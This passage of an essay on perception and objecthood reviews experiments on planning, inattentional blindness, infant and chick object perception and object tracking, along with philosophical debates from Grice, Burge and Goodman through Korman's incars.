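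Firestone and Scholl could answer that the words directed people's attention, which can also enlarge that early response. They treat some effects of attention as changes in the input to vision, a little like choosing to close one's eyes. This answer may defend their view of how the mind is organised, but it doesn't refute the content claim. If hearing "furniture" leads Mira to attend to the blotches in a way that makes them look like a desk, then what she heard has changed what she sees, even if it did so through attention. Their warnings about judgement, memory and task demands do more damage to the content claim, because if those explain the results, nothing looks any different.

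### What a planner leaves out

Mooney images show what knowledge can do, but the viewers have no purpose beyond answering the experimenter. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied people who were trying to get somewhere. Participants moved a blue dot through a maze on a screen, past seven blue obstacles, to a goal. The researchers proposed that a planner represents only some of the obstacles, a selection they call a construal. A good construal balances the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of keeping more obstacles in mind:

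VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is the construal, and π_c is the plan that would be best if the obstacles in c were the only ones. U is how well that plan does in the real maze, where every move loses a point. C is the number of obstacles in the construal, and VOR stands for "value of representation".

For example, suppose that the best route takes 12 moves and that only two obstacles affect it. A construal containing just those two has a value of −12 − 2 = −14. One containing all seven leads to the same route but has a value of −12 − 7 = −19. An empty construal incurs no penalty for obstacles kept in mind, but a planner who relies on it may keep steering into a wall she has left out, losing a point each time. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of all 128 possible construals of each maze, then used those values to calculate the probability that a planner would include each obstacle.

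In their first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes each and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Obstacles that the model was likely to include tended to get higher ratings. Because these ratings depend on people's judgments of their own awareness, the researchers also tested memory. In one experiment, 78 people planned a route before the obstacles disappeared, and later chose which of two places an obstacle had occupied. The critical obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered in choosing it. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were. In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones that the model included.

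Some obstacles might be more memorable even without planning, so Ho and colleagues showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same lengths of time without asking them to plan anything. Another 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. So planning affects what people attend to and remember. The results don't show that the neglected obstacles looked different to anyone, or that anyone failed to see them.

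Ho and colleagues left open how people could find the best construal. To determine that an obstacle isn't worth representing, their model has to plan both with it and without it, which is more work than representing everything. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people start with almost no obstacles in mind, imagine moving towards the goal, and add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it on their imagined path. They reanalysed all nine earlier experiments. In the one they compared most closely for memory, the two models did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for Chen and Cheyette's and 0.93 for Ho's. Chen and Cheyette's model was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered (0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment, and 0.95 against 0.74 in another).

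Chen and colleagues then designed a task in which the models make different predictions. People saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted which of five bins it would fall into. The ball was sure to hit some bumpers, but these made no difference to which bin it landed in. By the reasoning in Ho's model, they aren't worth representing. Other bumpers would make a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People had better memory for the bumpers that made no difference. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for Chen's model and −0.65 for Ho's, so Ho's model tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

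This finding distinguishes expectations from purposes, which usually go together. The participants' purpose was to name the right bin, but what they remembered depended on what they expected the ball to meet on the way. The displays were simple, with only one moving object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in a familiar place, people may also rely on what they already know to be important.

An object's position also affects whether people notice it. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not those neighbours affected the route. Ho's model fitted people's reports better once the researchers averaged its predictions over a "spotlight" three squares wide. In their own experiment, they told participants to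 keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and checked with an eye tracker, so the spotlight effect wasn't just due to where people looked. The spotlight's influence varied a good deal from person to person. Surprisingly, people finished faster on mazes where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal, so the ideal may leave out something that makes planning easier.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Ho's model from mazes to driving, where a driver who represents only the car she is overtaking may hit another one in the passing lane. The aim is to use how people drive to infer what they tend to overlook.

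These experiments bear only indirectly on the selection claim, because the planners chose among objects that the maze designers had already divided up. The designers drew seven separate blocks and asked about them one at a time. No one tested whether a person would treat two neighbouring blocks as a single wall when her route went round both, and as two when it went between them, which would be the human counterpart of the pusher and the lifter.

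### The gorilla and the red line

Attention has more dramatic effects when something unexpected appears. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an early experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen in which people watched overlapping films and counted basketball passes, and 79 percent missed a woman with an umbrella. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had a woman in a gorilla suit walk through the game for five seconds, and about half of the viewers didn't report her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It also happens outside the laboratory, and *Some See It, Some Don't* mentions pilots who concentrated on information projected onto the windshield and overlooked another aeroplane on the runway.

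People who are busy with one thing may answer "no" when an experimenter asks whether they noticed anything unusual. This answer is the usual evidence for the claim that an unexpected thing is no object at all for them. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, suspected that some of these people had seen more than they said. They ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom could be surprised only once.

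In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. 63.6 percent answered correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In another experiment, people who said they hadn't noticed anything unusual did better than chance at naming the line's colour. Even a group of 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at locating the line.

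These results are for groups, so they can't show whether a particular person saw the line. The 63.6 percent could mean that everybody had a faint impression of it, or that 27 percent knew the side and the rest were guessing. Nartker and colleagues favor the view that awareness comes in degrees, and their finding about the confident group makes it less likely that a few hesitant people account for the whole result.

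Some people in the later experiments saw nothing extra, which allowed the researchers to measure how reluctant people were to say "yes". The hit rate, H, is the proportion who say "yes" when something was there, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the proportion who say "yes" when nothing was. Two formulas separate people's sensitivity, d′, from their bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

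The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. In the fifth experiment H was 0.71 and FA was 0.073, which gives z-values of about 0.55 and −1.45. Sensitivity was therefore about 2.0, well above the 0 expected from guessing. The bias was 0.45, where 0 would mean no preference and a positive value means people were inclined to say "no", perhaps because they doubted a weak impression or didn't want to seem distracted from their task.

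So inattentional blindness is partly a matter of what people report. Forgetting may also contribute, since people are asked only after the event, but it can't explain why those who reported noticing nothing still got some details right. They may also have processed the shape unconsciously. Nartker and colleagues lean towards the view that these people were dimly aware of it, on the grounds that a deliberate answer about a thing's colour is normally a sign of conscious seeing. That inference seems a little hasty to me when the person has just said that she noticed nothing and the experimenter has told her to guess.

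An unexpected thing can still be an object for the perceiver. In the first experiment, more than 70 percent of people noticed a line they had no reason to expect. What people were looking for mattered more than whether they expected the extra item. In the fourth experiment, people counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle, while a black or white shape crossed the screen. The shape was equally unexpected whatever its colour, but 29 percent of people missed it when it was the colour they were tracking, compared with 87 percent when it was the other colour.

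A modest version of the claim may still hold for those who did say "no". In the last experiment, they did slightly better than chance on the colour and shape of the extra item, but not on which side of the screen it had been. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may take in an unattended thing only as part of a summary of the whole scene. If so, a viewer could be right that there was something orange without having singled out an orange object, just as a person can smell gas without knowing where it comes from.

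## Can a mind pick out a thing before it knows what to expect of it?

All the participants in the experiments with Mooney images and mazes had known for years what dogs, desks and walls are like. A better way to find out whether a mind needs such knowledge before it can perceive a particular thing is to study minds that have had little time to acquire it, as psychologists have done with babies and newly hatched chicks. If a four-month-old can single out an object without knowing what it is or what it is for, the reference claim can't be true of expectations about kinds and uses, though it might still be true of more basic ones.

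### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed 16 four-month-olds a black rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Adults see one rod. Babies can't say what they see, but they look less at a display as it becomes familiar, so the researchers repeated this one until each baby's looking time had fallen by half. They then took the block away and alternately showed the baby a complete rod and two short rods with a gap where the block had been. A baby who had seen a single rod behind the block should look longer at the two short rods, because they would be new to her.

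At the first showing, the babies looked at the complete rod for only 0.6 seconds longer than at the last of the original displays. For the broken rod, the increase was 32.2 seconds. A comparison group that had first watched a display in which only the top piece moved looked about equally at both rods, so babies do not simply find gaps more interesting.

The babies seem to have relied entirely on motion. When the rod stood still, they gave no sign of taking it for one thing, although its two ends matched in colour and lined up. When the top of a rod and an irregular polygon moved together behind the block, the babies treated the pair as one thing. Adults also saw the pair as connected, but they were less sure than they were with a plain rod. The babies weren't relying on knowledge of what objects usually look like, because that would have favoured the plain rod.

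This counts against the view that people first come to perceive objects by handling them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children build up the perception of objects over their first two years as they learn to coordinate their actions, and that before this they see only a "tableau" of surfaces. Mead's theory of grip and resistance suggests something similar. But four-month-olds, who can hardly reach for things and grasp them, still saw a whole rod. It does seem to matter that a thing moves in one piece, as it did for Mira's kettle, but a baby can see a thing move this way before she can move it herself.

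In work that Slater (1996) discusses, newborns, by contrast, looked longer at the *complete* rod after watching the partly hidden one, as though they had seen two pieces. Perhaps they can't yet use motion to connect surfaces, or don't see the motion well enough. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues reported in 2006 that newborns responded as if they had seen one rod when it jumped between positions instead of sliding, which favours the second explanation.

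### What does a long look mean?

All of these conclusions are based on how long babies looked at something, and critics have long doubted that looking times can support them. The groups are small, and fussy babies drop out (eight did in Kellman and Spelke's first experiment). A surprising event also tends to look different from an unsurprising one, so the baby may be reacting to a new colour or path without having expected anything.

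Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the second worry on 76 studies with 1,899 infants. In each study, babies first watched one event repeatedly, then saw an expected event and an unexpected one. Both of these usually looked new in some way. The researchers calculated two differences:

surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

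novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last repetition

The surprise effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect 1.7. The two effects varied with different factors, which suggests that surprise is not only a reaction to visual novelty. Babies who had grown more bored with the repetitions showed a larger novelty effect but no larger surprise effect, and the surprise effect decreased with age while the novelty effect did not. One test for publication bias suggested that some studies with weak surprise effects were missing, but another did not. The surprise effect is therefore probably real but modest, at a little under a third of a standard deviation.

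It is also harder to detect by other means. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured whether babies' pupils widened at impossible events, including some in which an object failed to hold together, and found no clear response. They tested only 21 babies, so this is weak evidence against the looking-time results. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, defend the method partly by pointing to the many other measures researchers have added to it.

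Another difficulty is that babies don't always prefer what is new. *ManyBabies 5* set out to test an influential model in many laboratories. According to this model, babies prefer the familiar at first and the novel later, and the change takes longer when the task is hard. A newborn who looks longer at a complete rod might therefore have seen two pieces and found the whole rod new, or seen a whole rod and still been interested in it. Repeating the display until she is bored makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

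### A duck, a ball and a screen

Some philosophers think that nobody can count or re-identify things without a sortal, a concept that settles what counts as one thing. Xu and Carey (1996) point out in *Infants' Metaphysics* that "How many are there in a pack of cards?" has no definite answer until someone says whether to count cards or suits. If perception also needs a sortal, and sortals such as "duck" bring expectations about ducks, then a baby who knows nothing about ducks couldn't perceive one as a single thing. Xu and Carey propose that babies begin with only one sortal, "physical object", which applies to anything that holds together and moves along a continuous path.

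In the first experiment, 10-month-olds saw a toy emerge from behind a screen on the left and go back, then an identical toy do the same at a separate screen on the right. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenter removed the screens, the babies looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds) than at two (7.5 seconds). They had apparently worked out that a single toy couldn't have crossed the gap unseen.

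Xu and Carey then used one wide screen. A toy duck, for example, came out on one side and went back, and then a ball came out on the other. Anyone who knows that ducks don't turn into balls will infer two toys. Babies already tend to look longer at two toys than at one, so the researchers first measured this preference with toys that had simply stood behind a screen. The table gives average looking times in seconds for an experiment with familiar things, such as a bottle and a ball.

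| | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, at first | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 10 months, after watching things emerge | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 12 months, at first | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 12 months, after watching things emerge | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The younger babies were no more surprised by a single object after watching a bottle and a ball emerge, but the older babies' preference reversed. In other experiments, 10-month-olds did adjust their expectations if they had seen both toys at once, when the toys' positions alone showed that there were two.

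The younger babies could tell the toys apart. Xu and Carey suggest that the babies did not decide whether there was one object or two, just as an adult might not decide after seeing a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in the same spot in the afternoon. The 10-month-olds whose parents said they understood at least two of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" did better, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers could not tell whether words help babies form sortals or sortals help babies learn words.

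The same change occurs when both things stay in view. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu describes babies looking at a duck perched on a car or a cup on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two things only if they had seen one move relative to the other. Twelve-month-olds needed only the difference in kind. So a 10-month-old may not be able to tell whether a cup on a saucer is one thing or two until somebody lifts the cup.

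### Can younger babies use what things look like?

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argued that Xu and Carey had made the task too hard. The babies in Xu and Carey's study had to remember what happened while the screen was up and compare it with what they saw after it was removed, which Wilcox and Baillargeon call event mapping. In an event-monitoring task, babies only have to judge whether the parts of a single continuing event fit together.

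*Object individuation in young infants* (1998) used screens of different widths in a monitoring task. A ball went behind one edge of a screen and a box came out at the other. Only the wide screen could hide both at once, so the event with the narrow screen was impossible if the ball and the box were two things. Babies of 7.5 months looked longer at the narrow-screen event. They didn't when a ball came out instead of a box, since a single ball could pass behind either screen. Wilcox and Baillargeon found the same pattern at 4.5 months.

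This would mean that the ability appears much earlier than Xu and Carey thought, but the result is uncertain. In *Object Individuation or Object Movement as Attractor?*, Kingo, Staugaard and Krøjgaard (2013) repeated the experiment with 80 babies aged 9.5 months, using a mechanised stage and an eye tracker. *Object Individuation in Infancy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed and reports no evidence in the data that the babies had used the differences between the objects.

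According to Lin (2024), when a small football patterned with coloured hexagons and a large red ball covered in glitter come out from behind a screen in turn, even 12-month-olds don't notice if only one ball turns out to be there. They may tell objects apart by kind, and both of these are balls. But Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) caution that things of different kinds usually differ in more ways than things of the same kind, so the babies may just need a larger difference.

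The dispute about ages concerns what babies can infer about things out of sight. Nobody in it denies that a 10-month-old sees the duck when it is in front of her. If Xu and Carey are right, she sees it without any expectations about ducks. If Wilcox and Baillargeon are right, she can also use its shape and colour to tell it from a box, but that doesn't require her to know what a duck is.

Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, raise the more radical possibility that babies do not represent individual objects at all. A baby who has seen a duck shape appear at two separate screens may expect a pattern with duck shapes at both, without any thought of how many ducks there are, just as a video camera records such patterns without counting anything. Hildebrandt and colleagues add that a system for predicting features would account for babies' behaviour in five of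 the six types of experiment they consider.

Their suggestion is hard to refute because, as they say, any visible difference in number is also a difference in features. That is a weakness as well as a strength, since testing the suggestion would require them to specify in advance which patterns babies have learned to expect. In the rod experiment, the babies had never seen the middle of the rod, so an expectation that merely copied what they had seen would have favoured the broken rod. The babies must at least have gone beyond the visible features, as if those features belonged to a single thing.

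### Chicks in a world where things jump

A four-month-old baby has watched many people and toys pass behind furniture, and may have learned from this to expect objects to be continuous. Researchers can't keep a baby from seeing such things, but they can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. A chick also becomes attached to the first conspicuous thing it meets and tries to stay near it, so its movements show where it takes that thing to be.

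In *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* (2021), chicks raised with one object on one background recognised it equally well on new backgrounds. They had therefore separated the object from its surroundings without seeing any other object. As with babies, this ability depended on motion. Slater mentions chicks that had become attached to a partly covered triangle and later preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one.

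In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks with a virtual object that never went behind anything. Later, two screens rose and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen than near the other. In a harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight chicks went to that screen.

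In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times. All four still spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared, much like four chicks from a normal world. A creature that simply learned to predict what it would see next should have gone to the opposite screen.

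This could be just a habit of going to where the object was last seen. That habit wouldn't explain the harder test, in which the object disappeared in the middle and the chicks went to one side, though they may have followed the screen that moved. Each group in the second experiment was also very small. Still, the experiments together suggest that chicks don't have to learn that things persist from experience with hidden objects, and that such experience doesn't easily teach them otherwise.

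Some of a chick's perception does depend on experience. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that jump about in full view do worse at finding hidden ones. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks learned to recognise objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Wood and colleagues suspect that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before hatching prepare the brain for objects. Like objects, these waves are connected patches that move continuously.

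On some theories, the brain works out its objects from predictions. Such a theory can accommodate the chicks if their model has continuous motion built in and does not revise it. But then the chicks' later predictions don't explain why they group the world into lasting things, because that grouping was already in place.

### Following a thing without knowing what it is

Adults can also keep track of a thing without relying on what it is. Someone who shouts that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman changes her mind twice about what she sees, but she means the same thing in the sky throughout. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs used this example in 1992 to introduce the object file, a temporary record that stays with a thing as it moves and changes. The visual system opens a file based on where something is, and can then add or replace information about its colour, shape or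 kind.

In one experiment, letters appeared briefly inside two boxes, and the boxes then moved to new places. When a letter reappeared, people named it faster if it was in the same box as before. They had apparently stored the letter in a mental file for that box. On a related account, vision attaches an index to each thing, and the index need not include any description of the thing. Hildebrandt and colleagues repeat a comparison between these indexes and the pins that a haulage manager moves across a map to track her trucks. A pin can follow the right truck even if she has forgotten what the truck is carrying.

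People often rely more on position than on appearance to judge whether an object is the same one they saw before. Xu and Carey mention an illusion of movement in which two shapes vanish and two others appear nearby. If the shortest path leads from a red square to a green circle, people see the square move and turn into the circle, even though another red square appears slightly farther away.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm devised a test of indexes in 1988. Ten identical crosses appeared on a screen, and up to five of them flashed. All ten then moved at random for several seconds, and the viewer had to say whether a particular cross was one of those that had flashed. People were usually right, even with five to follow. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that viewers would have made many more mistakes if they had been moving a single spotlight of attention from one cross to the next. Meyerhoff, Papenmeier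 and Huff (2017) emphasise in *Studying visual attention using the multiple object tracking paradigm* that the viewer has only the items' positions and movements to go on, since the items all look alike.

People can follow moving targets while losing track of almost everything else about them. Brian Scholl and colleagues found that when an item suddenly disappeared, viewers could say where it had been and which way it was going, but were poor at giving its colour or shape. Later studies showed that viewers often miss changes in a target's colour or shape as they follow it. When Pylyshyn numbered the targets at the start, people who knew which items were targets often couldn't say which target had which number. In research on babies, Kaldy and Leslie (2005) draw a related distinction between detecting that there is a new object and identifying which one it is.

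Viewers can track items well only if the items move and disappear in certain ways. They can follow items that slip behind a barrier and come out again, but they do much worse if the items shrink to nothing at its edge and grow back on the other side. In 2003 Kristy vanMarle and Scholl had items "pour" like sand from each position into the next. Viewers were bad at following these, though they could easily follow solid squares along the same routes.

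So our ability to follow a thing depends on whether it holds together and moves continuously, and hardly at all on its purpose or colour. If the visual system expects anything of an item before it can follow it, it expects cohesion and a continuous path. Seeing an item may require less than following it. Viewers had no trouble seeing the pouring items, just as Mira has no trouble seeing the milk she is pouring into her coffee.

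### The bush and the bear

Mira is walking in the woods at dusk and takes a bush for a bear. She wrongly expects it to be warm and furry and to come towards her. But she does see the bush, since otherwise she could hardly be mistaken about it, and the same is true of the sugar bowl she took for a cup. Light from the bush is reaching her eyes and causing her experience, and this seems to be what connects the experience with the bush.

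The British philosopher Paul Grice described the reverse case in 1961. Someone has hypnotised a man so that it looks to him as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there happens to be one there. If he would have had the same experience with the shelf empty, he isn't seeing the clock, although everything he expects of it may be true. So having mostly true expectations of a thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing it.

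The rod experiment extends the argument to more basic expectations. For half of the babies, there were two rods behind the block, lined up so that the gap didn't show. These babies apparently expected a single connected thing and were mistaken. They still saw both pieces of wood moving back and forth in front of them, even though their false expectation of cohesion led them to treat the two as one unit.

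Causal contact alone can't explain why a person sees one thing rather than another, because an experience has too many causes. The light that reaches Mira from the bush came from the sky, and only the leaves on the near side reflect it towards her. Yet she sees the bush, not the sky behind her or a layer of leaves. Grice thought that the bush must cause her experience in the way that a hand causes one when a person looks at it in good light, and he left the details to specialists. The work on babies and tracking helps to supply those details. Mira's visual system separates the bush from its background and can track it as she moves, but it doesn't separate out or track the sky's contribution to the light.

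### Burge's case against demanding more

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that many of his predecessors asked far too much of perceivers. He rejects the general idea behind their views, that a creature can represent bodies only if it can also represent the conditions that make this possible. W. V. Quine, for example, thought that a child who says "mama" isn't yet referring to a body, because she must first master expressions such as "same" and "another". P. F. Strawson connected thinking about particular things with having some way to re-identify them within a single system of space and time.

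His alternative starts from perceptual constancy. When Mira walks away from the bush until she is twice as far off, its image on her retina shrinks to half the height, but the bush doesn't seem to shrink. Her visual system separates what is due to the bush from what is due to her position. Burge thinks this separation distinguishes perceiving from merely reacting to stimulation, as a bacterium does when it moves towards light. Many animals, including some insects, have such constancies, and presumably very few of them have a concept of sameness or a theory of space.

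Psychologists explain constancy by principles that describe how a visual system gets from light to a perception. For example, the system may treat surfaces that move rigidly together as parts of one body. Burge insists that such a principle describes what the system does, and that neither the system nor the animal need represent it. Similarly, a cyclist who steers into a fall to keep her balance conforms to a rule of mechanics that she may never have heard of. On Burge's view, the resulting perceptual states are about bodies largely because bodies caused such states in the animal and its ancestors, and the animal dealt with those bodies successfully.

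Kellman and Spelke explained their results by suggesting that humans begin life with a *notion* of the world as made up of coherent things that move independently and persist. Burge thinks that babies' early sensitivity to bodies belongs to perception and requires no such notion. The rod experiment fits either account, since a baby who relies on motion and ignores colour could be applying a notion of coherence or could just have a visual system that responds to motion. The evidence from chicks seems to me to support Burge, because a notion that worked like a belief ought to weaken after thousands of counterexamples, whereas a fixed way of processing visual input would not.

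One might object that babies do more than conform to a principle. In an experiment that Wilcox and Baillargeon describe, three-month-olds watched a toy mouse pass behind a screen with a window, and they looked longer if the window was low enough to show the mouse but the mouse didn't appear. They seem to have had a definite expectation about this mouse. Burge can accept this, because expecting a particular mouse to appear in a window is different from representing the general principle that objects move continuously. Also, to expect anything of the mouse, the baby must already have singled it out.

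### Is there still a minimal expectation?

A defender of the reference claim can give up expectations about kind, colour and use and still have a good reply. When Mira sees the bush as a body, her visual system is ready to keep treating these leaves and branches as one thing while she moves and the wind blows, and to pick it up again if a tree trunk briefly hides it. Without this readiness, nothing in her would make the bush, rather than a patchwork of leaves, the thing she perceives. Burge accepts something close to this, since he connects perceiving things as bodies with an ability to track them. The readiness also resembles Husserl's "X", the sense of one particular thing.

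If an expectation can be the output of an unconscious process, it seems fair to call a readiness to follow whatever holds together an expectation, at least when the system registers that the thing has broken up or jumped. This readiness also avoids the circularity of forecasts about a cup's handle, because the system doesn't first have to represent any particular thing. So Burge's argument doesn't defeat the reply, provided that the reply requires only this readiness and not knowledge of the principle behind it.

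But it saves only a small part of the original claim. Mira's readiness helps explain why she perceives a whole bush and not just its front, which is closer to the selection claim. Like the expectations of the two drivers in front of matching barns, it doesn't explain why she is seeing this bush and not another. Seeing also doesn't always involve such readiness, since she can see mist between the trees without expecting it to hold together.

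The reference claim is more plausible when a perceiver has to follow something over time. If two identical discs move towards each other on a screen, overlap and separate, people may see them pass through each other or bounce apart. In 1997 Robert Sekuler and colleagues found that a click at the moment of contact makes people more likely to see a bounce. A viewer following the disc from the left may therefore end up watching a different disc if she hears a click, although the picture is the same. The click presumably suggests a collision, and so a different path.

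In the same way, Mira's expectations could determine which of the two matching cups she follows out from behind the cereal box, but once she is watching a cup, they don't determine which one she is seeing, any more than turning her head would. If they have led her to the wrong cup, she is seeing that cup and mistaking it for the first, as she did when the waiter swapped her cup.

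## Do observers create objects or select among those that are there?

Newly hatched chicks follow whatever holds together and moves continuously, but no experiment of this kind can settle whether an object's existence depends on observers. Gibson's affordances depend on animals but belong to things that exist whether or not animals do, while Mead thought that without organisms there would be only physical particles. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman went further and thought that even the particles depend on observers.

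### How to make a star

Goodman (1984) describes finding a stereo system in a room, with the turntable in a corner cabinet and a switch on the mantelpiece. The system was already there, but to find it he had to pick out the components from their surroundings, sort them by function and unite them into one whole. A visitor who had never seen such equipment would find no stereo system, and might see the books in the room only as fuel. Goodman concludes that finding an object involves a good deal of making.

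So far Goodman has made only the selection claim, but his argument about stars goes further. If a group of stars was a constellation before anybody picked it out, so was every other group, and a sky with only a hundred stars contains about 10^30 groups. If all of them are constellations, the word no longer distinguishes anything. So a group becomes a constellation only when someone chooses it. Goodman thinks the same is true of stars, because we make them "by drawing certain boundaries rather than others".

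The argument about constellations is good, but it doesn't carry over easily to stars. *Construction and Worldmaking* (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2009) reports the philosopher Hilary Putnam's reply that "Big Dipper" names a particular finite group of stars, and that people learn the name by learning which stars are in the group. Astronomers could add an eighth star to the Big Dipper just by agreeing to, but putting something on a list doesn't make it a star, and Jupiter wouldn't start burning hydrogen if they agreed to call it one.

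Goodman answered that Putnam was taking natural kinds for granted, and that a class becomes a kind only because somebody distinguishes it for some purpose. This answer concerns how objects are classified. People once classed Jupiter and Saturn as wandering stars but could still tell them apart.

Scheffler (1996), in *Worlds and versions*, finds two meanings of "world" in Goodman. A world may be a correct "version", Goodman's term for a theory, picture or other representation, or it may be what the version is about. People make worlds in the first sense, because they make theories. In the second sense they would have to make the stars, which Scheffler considers absurd. Stars are billions of years older than any word for them. Perhaps nothing existed *as a star* before anyone had the concept, but it doesn't follow that the stars did not exist.

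Goodman accepted that a version differs from its world. A sentence about a star, for example, isn't bright or far away. Scheffler asked how the stars could be old if we made them. Goodman replied in Partisan Review (1984) that we make the stars older than ourselves by making a version that places them long before us in its own space and time. This explains why astronomers *say* the stars are old, but it answers Scheffler's question only by restating Goodman's view.

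### Cookies and dough

Paul Boghossian raised a different objection in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). If our concepts cut up the world the way a cookie cutter cuts dough, there must be dough to cut, and it must have some properties before anyone cuts it, so not every fact can depend on our descriptions. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the objection forceful, but points out that others had already made it and that Boghossian doesn't discuss Goodman's replies.

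Goodman had denied that there is any dough. He thought that no elements are common to all versions, so two correct versions need not be two ways of grouping the same elements. De Donato-Rodríguez gives an example from geometry. In one system a point is the intersection of two lines, and in another points are basic and a line is a series of them. Each system can express all the truths of Euclid's geometry, yet they share no list of basic elements.

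In *Object Constructivism and Unconstructed Objects*, Remhof defends a more moderate position. He grants that something exists independently of us but denies that it consists of objects. An object must have identity conditions, which settle what counts as that object, and he thinks only our concepts supply them. We can say only that "something is there" apart from our concepts.

Remhof's main example is Pluto. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have cleared its neighbourhood of bodies of comparable size. Pluto fails the last condition, so it stopped counting as a planet although it hadn't changed. Remhof thinks that star clusters and stars depend on similar decisions.

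Pluto fails the new definition of a planet because other large bodies lie near its orbit, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find them. If we can say nothing about what exists apart from our concepts, it is hard to explain why the definition excluded Pluto and not Neptune. Remhof allows that some ways of organising the world are simpler or explain more than others. De Donato-Rodríguez borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which someone measures time by the Dalai Lama's pulse. The speed of every physical process would then depend on the Dalai Lama's health, and there would be no simple laws of nature. Goodman would reject such a clock for that reason. But nobody decided that pendulums should keep time with the Earth's rotation and not with a man's pulse.

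This partly supports Boghossian. There must be facts, such as which processes keep time with each other, that don't depend on how we describe them. Remhof could accept those facts and still deny that the world is divided into objects independently of our descriptions, so Boghossian's argument doesn't establish that stars existed before astronomers did.

### The car in the garage

Even if the world does contain objects, it is puzzling why we count the ones we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* credits Eli Hirsch with introducing the example of an "incar" in 1976. When Mira's car is in the garage, there is an incar exactly where the car is. Unlike the car, the incar can't leave. As Mira backs out, the incar shrinks at the threshold and an "outcar" appears and grows. When one metre of a four-metre car is outside, there is a three-metre incar and a one-metre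 outcar. Korman, in *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness*, stresses that this would look exactly like a car leaving a garage. He also warns against confusing an incar with a car that is merely in a garage, since such a car can drive away.

An incar is a supposed object made up of whatever part of a car is inside a garage, so it shrinks and vanishes as the car drives out. Hardly anyone believes in incars, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Some philosophers deny that there are incars or cars, and accept only particles. Others say that cars exist relative to our way of thinking and incars relative to another. A third group accepts incars, along with countless other objects that nobody has a word for. Korman wants to keep the ordinary view that there are cars and no incars. John Hawthorne objects that anyone who accepts islands should accept incars, since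 an island also seems to shrink and vanish as the tide covers it. Korman replies that the island is still there under the water, whereas an incar would cease to exist although nothing had happened to the metal. He considers this difference important but doesn't try to explain why.

There is a more practical reason to prefer cars. Anyone who tracks an incar and an outcar needs two lengths, which always add up to four metres. They also have to accept two strange laws of nature: the outcar grows by exactly as much as the incar shrinks, and the incar shakes when somebody kicks the outcar. Anyone who tracks a single rigid car needs only one number, and both laws follow from the car's rigidity. So a creature that needs to predict what will happen in the garage does better to think in terms of cars, whatever its language.

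None of this proves that incars don't exist. Someone who accepts countless objects can agree that incars are useless and still insist that they exist. But on that view, observers select objects rather than create them, much as James's sculptor finds one statue in a block that contains a thousand.

### Lines in the sea

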